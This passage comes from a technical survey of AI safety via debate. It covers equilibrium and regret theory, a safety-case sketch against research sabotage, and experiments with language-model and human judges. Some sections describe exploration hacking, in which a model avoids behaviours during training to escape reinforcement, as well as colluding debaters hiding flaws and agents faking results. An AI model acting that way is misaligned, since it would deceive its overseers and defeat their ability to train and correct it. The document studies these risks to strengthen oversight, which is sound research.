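Li and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, who can see Alice's whole tree of claims and ask about any of the claims at the bottom. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least

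(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgements. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, this is 52.

To see why, suppose first that Alice's claim is true. If the argument is sensitive, there is some set of claims at the bottom that the checker rarely asks about, even though changing their answers would reverse the conclusion. Now suppose a second world differs only in the answers to those claims, so Alice's claim is false there. Alice can behave as she did before. Unless the checker happens to ask about one of the changed claims, it sees the same thing in both worlds and must reach the same verdict.

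This limit applies to the combined effort of Bob and the judge, including the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so it doesn't contradict the results in which the judge needs only one human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge could settle the tree of 970,299 claims with one question to a person, but only after the debaters had worked through the whole tree.

It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can question but not look inside. All the theoretical work on AI debate that Li and colleagues review makes this assumption. It prevents the use of some of the most powerful results about checking computations, which fail when part of the judge's procedure is a black box. These include the proof that a single debater with unlimited computing power can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone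 could apply those methods to people, since this would require something like the source code of human judgement. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about how people judge, or for a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

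## Whether training reaches the equilibrium, and what happens if it does not

Most of the error figures so far assume equilibrium play, which training will at best approximate. If each debater has an assigned side, an approximation is enough, because a small departure from equilibrium changes the judge's error only slightly. Measuring the departure is the harder problem.

### What a small departure costs

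Let v be the wrong debater's chance of winning in equilibrium and u its actual chance. Suppose that neither debater could gain more than d by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call an approximate equilibrium. The right debater has a strategy that holds any opponent to v or less. Switching to it would gain the right debater at least u − v, and no switch gains more than d, so

u ≤ v + d.

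The same reasoning applied to the wrong debater gives u ≥ v − d. The judge's error, measured as the wrong debater's chance of winning, therefore rises by at most d.

In the two-by-two debate from the beginning, the value v was 0.2. If both debaters choose between their arguments by coin toss, the wrong debater wins 22.5% of the time. If the other kept tossing a coin, the right debater could cut this to 15% by always playing b, and the wrong debater could raise it to 30% by always playing d. Each could therefore gain 0.075 by switching alone. The error of 0.225 differs from v by 0.025, which is less than that gain.

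This limit applies to the chance of a wrong verdict, but the harm can grow faster. In the example of the company deciding whether to release a program, suppose that d averages 0.01 over all debates and that the whole departure falls on flawed programs, which are one case in ten. The wrong debater could then win 15% of the debates about flawed programs instead of 5%, and the expected loss would rise from 0.19 to 0.39.

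The limit also fails when debaters choose their own answers, because a debater's payoff no longer measures the judge's error. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, both debaters tell the truth in equilibrium if a liar's chance of beating an honest opponent is below ½. Telling the truth instead of lying then raises a debater's chance of winning by ½ minus that chance, so if d is 0.03, each debater may lie some of the time.

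| Liar's chance against an honest opponent | Share of debates in which each debater may lie | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.26 |
| 0.45 | 60% | 0.58 |

The closer a liar's chance of winning is to even, the less a debater loses by lying, so the same tolerance d allows more lies. A protocol's design can also require a very small d. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where the early rounds carry tiny stakes, needs a d that shrinks by a factor of ρ, the stability limit, with every extra level.

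### Average play and current play

Players can approach an equilibrium by keeping their regret low. A player's regret is how much more it would have won in total by repeating the best single move in every round.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and both open with rock. Each then plays the move that would have done best against all the opponent's moves so far, keeping their current move if it is tied for best. They always make the same move as each other, playing rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. After 135,451 rounds, each has played rock 33.6% of the time, paper 33.1% and scissors 33.3%, which is very close to the equilibrium of one third each. The best single move would have been paper, which would have won only 301 more rounds than it lost, so the regret is about 0.002 per round.

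But both players have just played rock 900 times in a row. Their average play is nearly impossible to exploit, while anyone who knew their current play would win every round with paper.

Low regret brings average play close to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Let u now be player 1's average payoff, and let r₁ and r₂ be the players' average regrets per round. Player 1 can earn at most u + r₁ against player 2's average strategy, and is guaranteed at least u − r₂ by playing their own average strategy. When both players use their average strategies, player 1's payoff therefore lies between u − r₂ and u + r₁, and neither player can gain more than r₁ + r₂, the d of the previous calculation, by switching.

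A developer who trains two debaters usually keeps the latest versions. If training cycles, the latest pair in the two-by-two debate might be a against d, where the wrong debater wins 60% of the time, even though the average error over training is close to 20%. Saving earlier versions and drawing one at random for each debate would bring the error towards that average.

Another approach is to train one debater against an opponent that has had time to adapt to it. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this on debates about how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two debaters argue for different treatments by taking turns to reveal some of 44 facts about the patient, and a neural network trained on preferences between treatments judges the debate. In one version, a debater argued with a copy of itself that the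 researchers updated every 100,000 steps. In the other, they trained the first debater for 4,000 steps, then trained its opponent against it for 100,000 steps, and repeated this 500 times. The first debater therefore had to argue against something close to the best reply. Sukovic and Radanovic report that debaters trained against each other learned to choose evidence that is hard to refute. However, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on d, because a better opponent might find a larger gain.

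### Games with 2^1000 strategies

Standard methods for minimising regret keep a weight for every strategy, which is impossible when a strategy can be any sequence of sentences. In a short talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) suggested that there are 2^1000 strategies and that this may be a low estimate.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each debater can consult an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The oracle represents an AI system that is good at finding replies, and each consultation counts as one step, however long it would take in practice.

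Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that even with an exact best-reply oracle, efficient methods can still have regret on the order of √N, where N is the number of strategies. A smooth oracle, which adds a random number to each strategy's past total before picking the highest, removes this problem. A player who always gives the exact best reply to the past is predictable, like the two rock-paper-scissors players, and the noise makes the player harder to exploit.

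With a smooth oracle, a known method called follow-the-perturbed-leader has an expected regret over T rounds on the order of

√(T ln N).

For N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693, so bringing the average regret down to 0.01 takes about seven million debates, ignoring constant factors. That is a lot, but feasible, unlike 2^1000 steps.

Chen and colleagues' own theorem also covers internal regret, which is the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. In the rock-paper-scissors example, internal regret is large, because a player would have won a third of the rounds by playing paper whenever it played rock. Their algorithm keeps both kinds of regret on the order of √(T ln N) with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chance of failure chosen in advance. It calls the oracle T log(T/δ) times in every round. For seven million debates and δ = 0.01, that is about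 140 million calls per debate. Hazan, one of the researchers, said in his talk that the algorithm was not yet practical.

A zero-sum debate doesn't need the stronger guarantee. When both players have low ordinary regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a lottery over pairs of moves in which neither player would gain by committing to a fixed move before the draw. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the lottery picks rock for both, paper for both or scissors for both, each with probability one third.

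In every two-player zero-sum game, the players' separate strategies, taken from such a lottery and played independently, form a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues write that in zero-sum games the lotteries themselves are all Nash equilibria, but the rock-paper-scissors lottery is not, because a player who drew rock would know that the opponent had drawn rock too, and would switch to paper. The separate strategies from that lottery, which play each move one third of the time, do form an equilibrium. The proof of the general result is the one above with both regrets equal to zero, and it also shows that the lottery's average payoff is the value of the game. So if the debaters have assigned sides and almost no regret, the judge's average error over all of training is close to the equilibrium error, even if the latest debaters are still cycling.

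### An early experiment with noise

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in debates between language models. They drew 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the text. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge. Each debate lasted up to five rounds. In each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either voted or asked for more debate.

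The researchers used four settings. In the control, the models always produced their most probable next word. In the second, they added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the judge's probabilities before showing them to each debater. In the third, the debaters chose their words with some randomness. The fourth combined both kinds of noise.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy settings than in the control, and most often in the combined one. That improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), as was the fall in the number of debates without a verdict (p = 0.035). But a simple correction for the three comparisons with the control would raise the first p-value to 0.135, which is not significant.

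The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it ran in December 2023 and January 2024 on a model that newer ones have long surpassed. It also did not test the theorem, because nobody trained the debaters or measured their regret, and random word choice is only loosely related to the oracle's noise. In the published transcripts, debaters repeat the same quotation round after round and stop mid-sentence at a 500-character limit. On one question, the judge voted for debater A in two of the settings, even though A defended opposite answers in them.

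### From equilibrium to an error rate in deployment

Even if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, a developer would still have to show that the resulting system is safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what that would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

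The setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The argument depends on four claims. In these claims, ε′ is the agent's error rate after training, and ε is a slightly higher rate that the company can tolerate in use.

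| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that debaters of realistic size can play one, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the debaters haven't avoided better strategies |
| In any approximate equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a share ε′ of cases | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument, and tests of the human judges |
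| The error rate stays below ε in use | Proof that the company keeps debating the agent's answers and retrains it often enough |
| An error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and of how many the agent could get away with |

The first claim is about the debaters' general policies, not their moves in a single debate. An approximate equilibrium therefore means that neither debater could improve its average reward with different training.

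For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and consults a judge on each. Even this procedure might go wrong. A debater could change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time wouldn't notice. People may also share a bias, in which case more training makes the debaters better at exploiting it. Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that small errors along the way don't change the final answer, and they leave that box in their diagram blank.

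The third claim relies on continued training. In use, a debate evaluates every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the results. Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2018 proposal, showed why this may be enough when no single decision can do much damage. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system is at most on the order of

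(the most harm one decision can do) × (the number of decisions between updates) × √(the total number of decisions).

A hundred times as many decisions would therefore raise this limit only tenfold.

An average error rate may mislead when applied to the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain at least 30. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could make 1,000 errors in the hundredth and still have an error rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it for the worst effect, so their argument needs a limit on errors within each run. It also needs the resets to prevent the agent from spreading a plan over several runs.

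Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet. They intend it for settings where serious harm requires many errors, and for systems that aren't extremely superhuman.

### Strategies that training never tries

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a major gap in the first claim. Training can only reward strategies that the debaters try. Suppose the right debater in the two-by-two debate always plays a and never tries b. The wrong debater learns to play d and wins 60% of the time. The right debater could gain 0.6 by switching to b, but because the results have stopped changing, training appears to have reached an equilibrium with d = 0.

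A capable model might cause this on purpose. To keep from acquiring a habit, such as revealing a certain kind of flaw to people, it can avoid the behaviour throughout training, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee that it isn't happening, but don't know how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze the first debater and keep training the second against it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, the second had little left to gain. The drop in reward is a direct estimate of d for one side, but this test would miss an argument that the second debater was also avoiding. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to require looking inside the models as well as at their behaviour.

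A reader commenting on the web version published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) objected that the guarantee may be almost as hard to obtain as alignment itself. A model might know a password that people could easily check but that trial and error would never find. To ensure that the model reveals everything of this kind, developers would have to ensure that it tries to tell people what it knows, which is close to the original goal. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving as long as training continued, so developers would have no clear sign of when play was good enough.

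This is a serious objection to the first claim as a worst-case guarantee. The objection is weaker if the developer only needs to rule out hidden strategies that a model of known ability could plausibly have found. The reader accepted that this seems feasible in some cases.

### When both debaters can gain

All the results in this section on approximate equilibrium and regret rely on the debate being zero-sum. If it isn't, low regret doesn't generally lead to a Nash equilibrium, and the judge's error may not have a single value.

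*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, warns against well-meant changes such as rewarding both debaters for good proposals or penalising both when a debate is inconclusive. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Mentioning the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points if the judge follows the explanation, but the judge has a 10% chance of getting confused. If the debater starts with a 50% chance of winning, its options are as follows.

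| If the judge gets confused | Expected reward for staying silent | Expected reward for mentioning the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth ½ to each | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

A penalty meant to encourage clarity gives both debaters an interest in keeping the judge confident, whether or not the confidence is justified, and this makes the debater hide a fatal flaw. Shared rewards invite the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared, because two debaters who agree on a plausible falsehood can both be rewarded. With zero-sum rewards, no agreement can leave both better off, so each has a reason to break it.

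But opposite rewards don't guarantee opposite goals. A reader of the post pointed out that one debater might learn to want a person's finger on the reward button and the other to want no current in the wire. They could then cooperate to unplug the button and press it against the finger. Opponents can also want the same outcome because their beliefs differ. If one person thinks a sweet is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, both are happy for the first to eat it. The post assumes that the debaters are copies of the same system, which would remove most of these differences.

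### Odd and even numbers of debaters

Even a slight shared interest can reverse the result of a debate. In Sornwanee's model of a judge who ignores selection, three debaters who slightly prefer the judge to be wrong all give the false answer, whereas two would tell the truth. Each debater gets 1 if the judge picks it and loses a small amount if the judge is right. Debaters choose their answers in turn, and those who back the winning answer have equal chances of being picked. In a long enough debate, the answer with more supporters wins, and the truth wins a tie if it is slightly easier to support.

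Take e = −0.1 and suppose that the truth does have this advantage. With two debaters, we can work backwards from the second.

| First debater's answer | Second debater's reward for the truth | Second debater's reward for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| False | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second debater tells the truth whatever the first does. The first would therefore get −0.1 for the falsehood and 0.4 for the truth, so it tells the truth too.

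With three debaters, the third joins the first two if they agree. If they disagree, the third decides the result and chooses the falsehood, because it gets 0.5 for that and 0.4 for the truth. The second debater can foresee this. If the first has told the truth, the second gets ⅓ − 0.1 = 0.23 for agreeing and 0.5 for choosing the falsehood, which the third will then support. If the first has chosen the falsehood, the second gets ⅓ for joining it and nothing for the truth. The second and third therefore always choose the falsehood. The first would get nothing for the truth and ⅓ for the falsehood, so all three give the false answer.

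Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues for any number of debaters, as long as e and the truth's advantage are small enough. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, the pattern reverses, so an odd number of debaters gives the true answer and an even number gives the false one. The same backward induction covers the two remaining combinations.

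| Truth is slightly | Debaters slightly prefer the judge to be | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to support | Right | True | True |
| Easier to support | Wrong | True | False |
| Harder to support | Right | False | True |
| Harder to support | Wrong | False | False |

With an even number of debaters, the result depends on whether the truth is easier to support, much as the original argument for debate does, while with an odd number it depends on the debaters' goodwill, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who trusts the evidence more than the debaters therefore has reason to use two debaters rather than three.

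The result for two debaters is also more robust than the result for three. When the truth has the advantage, telling it is a dominant strategy for both debaters, even if they choose simultaneously, as long as a wrong verdict is worth less than half as much to them as winning. When three debaters choose simultaneously, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both equilibria, so the bad result depends on the order of speaking.

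The model comes from a short, single-author preprint with no experiments. It also leaves out refutation, because each piece of evidence only adds support to the speaker's own answer. A lone honest debater can therefore never expose the majority's mistake, however obvious it is.

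## Experiments with language models and people: how measured error compares with the models

An experiment on debate measures how often a judge picks the right answer when particular debaters argue. The judge's error with those debaters is 100% minus that accuracy, and it equals the equilibrium error only if both debaters play about as well as they can.

The measured error can be far from the equilibrium error. In the two-by-two debate from the beginning, the equilibrium error is 0.2. If the right debater always played b and the wrong debater always played d, the measured error would be 0. If they always played a and d, it would be 0.6.

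When debaters are assigned sides, one who misses its best arguments lowers the judge's measured error if it is defending the wrong answer and raises it if it is defending the right one. An experimenter could therefore get an upper limit on the equilibrium error by keeping the honest debater fixed and searching for the strongest possible dishonest opponent, but few have tried this.

Accuracy also measures only whether the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not guarantee that the judge's other conclusions from the transcript are correct.

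### Recognising digits from a few pixels

The image experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 comes closest to measuring an equilibrium error, because a program searched for each debater's best moves. Both debaters saw a whole handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn and four or six in total. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They couldn't misreport a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke.

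The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from random stroke pixels. It gave each digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations against this judge and picked the most promising one.

In the main version, the liar had to name its digit at the start. The program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won overall if it won any of those games. In the other version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge ended up favouring any wrong one. The table shows how often the judge was right.

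| Pixels | Liar names a digit? | Random pixels | Debate, honest debater first | Debate, liar first | Debate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | No | 48.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | No | 59.4% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |

When the liar named a false digit, debate with six pixels reduced the judge's error to 11.1%, from 40.6% with six random pixels. Much of this gain comes from the naming. An honest debater who knows the false digit can choose pixels that rule it out, whereas random pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. If the liar names nothing, the debaters' pixels also have to rule out all nine, and debate reduces the error by only 15 percentage points.

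The 11.1% approximates the equilibrium error. Taking the liar's best result from nine imperfect searches biases the estimate in the liar's favor, so the researchers averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, accuracy was 87.7%, an error of 12.3%. Even though average accuracy is high, debaters who were free to choose their answers could profitably lie on the roughly one image in nine where a lie wins, because they can see the image.

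This experiment is the closest test of feature debate, the fact-revealing model. The debaters take turns revealing a fixed number of true facts. The judge has a roughly correct prior because it learned from the same kind of images. It also neglects selection, because it learned from random pixels and interprets chosen ones as if they were random. In the earlier survey example, a judge like this did worse with answers chosen by two opponents than with random ones. In this experiment, the chosen pixels were more informative than random ones in every version. This supports the assumption that the true side has an advantage, at least for digits.

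In debate, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge's average performance on random pixels therefore did little to predict which lies would succeed. Irving and colleagues suspect that the restriction to stroke pixels caused this pattern. It prevented an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

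The researchers also tried a version with people, in which two debaters discuss whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult because one false claim about the picture soon required others. Feature debate leaves out this kind of high-level argument, but the researchers did not test it formally.

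### Human debaters

Five years later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate between people. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Chen and colleagues also used, and were about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers and could support them with short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

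The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When OpenAI's GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The study's design gave judges a nearly correct prior. The stories were fictional, so judges had little relevant information before the debate, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They updated less accurately. When they were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

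The errors also show how far the debaters were from best play. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or immediately after changing sides. The researchers estimate that faulty questions capped the possible accuracy at about 92.5%. These findings suggest that better debaters and judges could reduce the 16% error rate.

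But better liars could increase the error, and that increase is harder to estimate from transcripts, because it requires inventing a lie that nobody told and guessing whether it would have worked. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after each debate, so that play would get as close to a Nash equilibrium as their limited data allowed. They acknowledge that dishonest strategies may exist that their debaters didn't find. Training that makes AI systems poor liars may also explain part of the true side's advantage in experiments with them. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in only 60% when a person did.

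Training can improve a debater considerably. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself, and saved versions along the way. They estimate that the starting version won 31% of rounds against the other versions and the fully trained one won 67%. The starting version was therefore far from best play, and the same may be true of other models that researchers have only prompted to debate. Judge accuracy measured with such models is weak evidence of judge accuracy at equilibrium.

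### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave their judges all the relevant facts. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a computer could check.

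Their format differs from the zero-sum models because the critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. Neither has to defend an answer they think is wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves every solution scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, rather than repeating what it had heard.

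| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

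With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In all three successful pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

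The first condition, which nearly all the mathematical models assume, is that the debaters know more than the judge. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so debate brought them to the critic's level but not beyond it. The second condition is that the judge updates correctly. A judge who only summarises two opposing statements gets little information from either.

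Rebuttals almost never changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who heard only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who heard the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the theoretical models, a reply can reverse the result, as in the staircase example. But these judges could see the whole problem, so they knew where to look after one good criticism. The experiment also didn't train the debaters, and the prospect of a rebuttal might still discourage bad arguments during training.

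### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured judges' beliefs both before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Using copies made the debaters equally capable, as most of the game-theoretic models assume.

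The study included 507 people in five experiments. About half the people in each experiment began with a false general view of the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Among people who judged a single debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard one adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be significant.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues tested some judges with their existing beliefs and instructed others to start from a true or false view.

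| Judge | Starting view | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Its own | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own | 85.3% | 79.0% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Its own | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True, by instruction | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False, by instruction | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False, by instruction | 3.5% | 20.2% |

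These results bear on the assumption that the judge's prior is correct. A judge with a wrong prior can update perfectly and still end up wrong, as in the example of the misjudged switches, so low final accuracy doesn't by itself show bad reasoning. But the same debates moved the two groups of instructed Claude judges slightly further apart, which suggests that each group's starting view affected how it read the arguments. The instructions may also have confused the judges, who were told both to stick to an assigned perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough.

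People's confidence was informative but too high. When they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, they were correct 75% of the time. Combining judges helped more. When groups voted on the answer, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Even so, an individual judge's error of 42% is far higher than the 16% in the 2023 study. One reason is that many judges started with a mistaken belief. Another may be that the earlier judges could trust the quotations, much as in the models with verifiable evidence, whereas these judges heard arguments in the debaters' own words. Carro and colleagues also note that the debaters defended fixed statements, so the study measures average performance, not how a judge would do against the most misleading claim a debater could find.

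### Speaking order

Speaking last is an advantage in both the mathematical models and the digits experiment. At six pixels, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 3 percentage points when the liar had named a digit and by 14 points when it had not.

An AI judge also favoured the second speaker in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the second debater could see the first one's argument in each round, it won far more often than chance in all but one pairing of models. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show how this affects the judge's error. Models were also more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, which the researchers had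 measured separately. This would favour the correct answer on questions where the models know it.

People may respond in the opposite way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion that people may anchor on what they hear first. However, the study used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the gap could come from differences between the stories.

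Liu and colleagues also found that rhetorical techniques, such as jargon and fallacies, shifted verdicts towards whichever side used them. A judge who updated correctly on the evidence would not respond to jargon.

*When Order Matters* (2026) reports a first-speaker advantage among AI models too, but in group discussions that end with a majority answer. Putting the strongest model last reduced both its influence and the group's accuracy. The study doesn't test the zero-sum models, because no separate judge picks a winner. A designer correcting for speaking order would still have to measure its effect on the actual judge, because even the direction of the effect seems to vary.

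### The missing payoff table

Nobody appears to have estimated a payoff table over arguments, which would give the most direct comparison with the models. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines two related measures. A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer over a given opponent's, averaged over both assignments of sides. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when a debater argues against a copy of itself. A table of win rates would compare debaters rather than arguments, and each entry would average over many questions and arguments.

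To estimate the value of a debate, researchers would have to fix a list of arguments for each side of one question and show the judge every pairing. With ten arguments per side, that is 100 pairings, each repeated often enough to estimate the judge's probability of error. This would be practical with an AI judge, and a linear program would then give the equilibrium error. The result would hold only for the listed arguments, so a strong lie that nobody had thought of could make the true error higher.
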